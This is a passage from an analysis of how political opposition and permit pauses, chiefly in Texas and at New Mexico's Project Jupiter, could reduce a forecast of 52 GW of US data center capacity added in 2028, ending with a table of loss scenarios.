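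The pipeline's completion date then slipped from August 2026 to February 2027 (Stan's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026)). In September, Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, a formal claim that events outside a company's control have affected a contract. Oracle wanted the right to suspend some payments if the campus missed its planned 2028 opening (TradingPedia's *Oracle Moves to Limit Risk on Flagship AI Data Center* (2026)).

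The fuel cells also need a state air permit. In October the developers changed their design to cut permitted emissions by about 35%, and the state needed more time to review it. Ashraf's *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay* reports that the firm building the power system waived its right to a decision by 23 November to avoid a possible refusal. KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026) reports that the decision will probably be made under Governor-elect Deb Haaland, who plans to pause large data center development on her first day.

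Several of Project Jupiter's buildings are finished but have no power. Public opposition is only part of the cause, because the developers also started building before they had secured a fuel supply. If Goldman counted all of the campus's capacity in its 2028 forecast, losing it would remove nearly 5% of the 52 GW.

### How long could Texas pause?

Texas is the most important state for the forecast because it has the largest share of planned capacity and a new governor who has promised to stop issuing permits. ERCOT, the state's grid operator, stopped approving new large grid connections in August. In September, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centers and their power plants, but the regulator resumed reviews in mid-November, two weeks after he lost re-election. ERCOT's hold on connections remained in place. Its audit of proposed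 projects is due by 10 December, and the state utility commission meets to discuss it a week later.

Developers now have about two months before Hinojosa takes office on 19 January. Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* reports that the regulator approved about 5 GW of on-site gas plants within days of resuming reviews. Cleanview expects the regulator to approve another 4 to 8 GW before then. Hinojosa has said she cannot stop data centers that already have permits, so the threat of a pause could lead developers to start some projects sooner.

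Rystad Energy's main estimate is that the pause would delay about 3 GW by three months or more, assuming it lasts until new rules take effect in September 2027. Developers would still build that capacity. If regulators then took six to eight months to issue approvals, instead of about two, the delay would affect about 7 GW. A one-year extension would delay more than 10 GW.

Gordon Johnson of the investment adviser GLJ Research told CBS News that Hinojosa's victory could stall 13 GW in Texas. He argued that she would not need a new law because Abbott had already created the moratorium, but he said this before the regulator resumed its reviews. Rystad Energy's estimate is more useful for 2028 because it gives speculative projects little or no weight and separates delays from cancellations.

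### Why 2028 is more exposed than 2027

In early October, a month before the elections, Goldman argued that opposition had left the outlook through 2027 "largely unchanged". Its analysts based this on project data rather than polls, and acknowledged that public sentiment had become more negative. Their argument was sound for 2027 because developers had already started most of the buildings due by then, and moratoriums rarely stop construction that is under way.

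The same argument is weaker for 2028. Suppose a Texas project still needs a permit when Hinojosa's pause begins. If the pause ends in September 2027 and approval takes two more months, construction can begin in November 2027. A building that takes 12 months would open in November 2028, in time to count toward that year's capacity, but one that takes 18 months would open in May 2029.

Only some of the unstarted projects face this problem. Rystad Energy finds that 16% of the planned capacity it expects developers to build still needs approval. If that share applied to Goldman's 52 GW forecast, about 8 GW would be at risk, roughly a third of the 26 GW that developers have not started. This is a rough estimate because the 16% may also cover other years.

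Texas might add roughly 9 GW of the forecast capacity in 2028. If half of that came from projects that had not yet started, even a pause that stopped all of them would remove less than 5 GW.

The elections could also reduce construction by making investors more cautious, even where developers have permits. Shares in the data center company Core Scientific fell 11.6% after the results. According to Freedom Bunker, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders were discussing whether to lower expectations for construction the following year.

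### Can developers go somewhere else?

Baron Fung of the research firm Dell'Oro Group expected companies that could not build in Ohio to shift some of their demand to other sites. Rystad Energy finds that about half of the unstarted capacity it expects is in states that have neither a statewide pause nor a change of regulator, including Virginia, Pennsylvania, Arizona and Indiana.

A developer that moves a project because of local opposition can still add capacity in 2028 only if it already has another site with permits and power. One that starts looking for land in 2027 will be far too late. Expanding a campus the company already owns is easier, and some companies are considering it. Companies can also build abroad, which would meet demand for computing but reduce US capacity. Alphabet announced a $15 billion data center investment in Malaysia the day after the elections.

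Data centers with on-site power don't have to wait for the grid, but they still need state permits. Texas's pause applied to air permits for private power plants, and Project Jupiter is still waiting for its air permit. These delays make permits already issued more valuable. Texas data centers now have permits for about 26 GW of on-site gas plants, though developers still have to obtain the engines and turbines.

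Tax revenue gives local officials a reason to approve projects. Oracle representatives have said that OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, will pay the city about $30 million a year even after a tax abatement, and Kern found that the city's sales tax revenue through May was 34% higher than a year earlier. But rents have also risen by nearly 50%, and estimates of permanent jobs range from about 100, in The Texas Tribune, to Oracle's 1,000. The November results suggest that these benefits have not persuaded many voters.

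### How much of the 52 GW could opposition remove?

Goldman's forecast already allows for ordinary delays and cancellations, so the calculation below covers only additional losses. It assumes that the 26 GW already under construction opens on time and that opposition affects only the half not yet started. Capacity delayed until 2029 or later counts as lost. All the results are our own.

| Additional loss from the unstarted 26 GW | Capacity lost in 2028 (GW) | Capacity opened in 2028 (GW) |
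|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 52 |
| Rystad Energy's main estimate, if all of it was due in 2028 | 3 | 49 |
| A quarter | 6.5 | 45.5 |
| Half | 13 | 39 |
| All | 26 | 26 |

Losing a quarter of the forecast 52 GW would require restrictions to affect more projects than Rystad Energy expects, or regulators to be slow to issue permits after the Texas pause. At 70% utilization, the remaining 39 GW would draw about 27 GW of power, compared with 36 GW for the full forecast. Losing half would probably require long pauses in several large states. Even then, developers would open more than twice as much capacity as Goldman expects for 2026.

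Opposition would have to remove 24 GW, or more than nine-tenths of the unstarted capacity, to bring 2028 additions down to the 28 GW a year in Goldman's gas outlook. The net loss could be smaller than the capacity that restrictions stop. Turbines, transformers and electricians are scarce, so a pause in Texas could free some of them for a project in another state that would otherwise have opened late.
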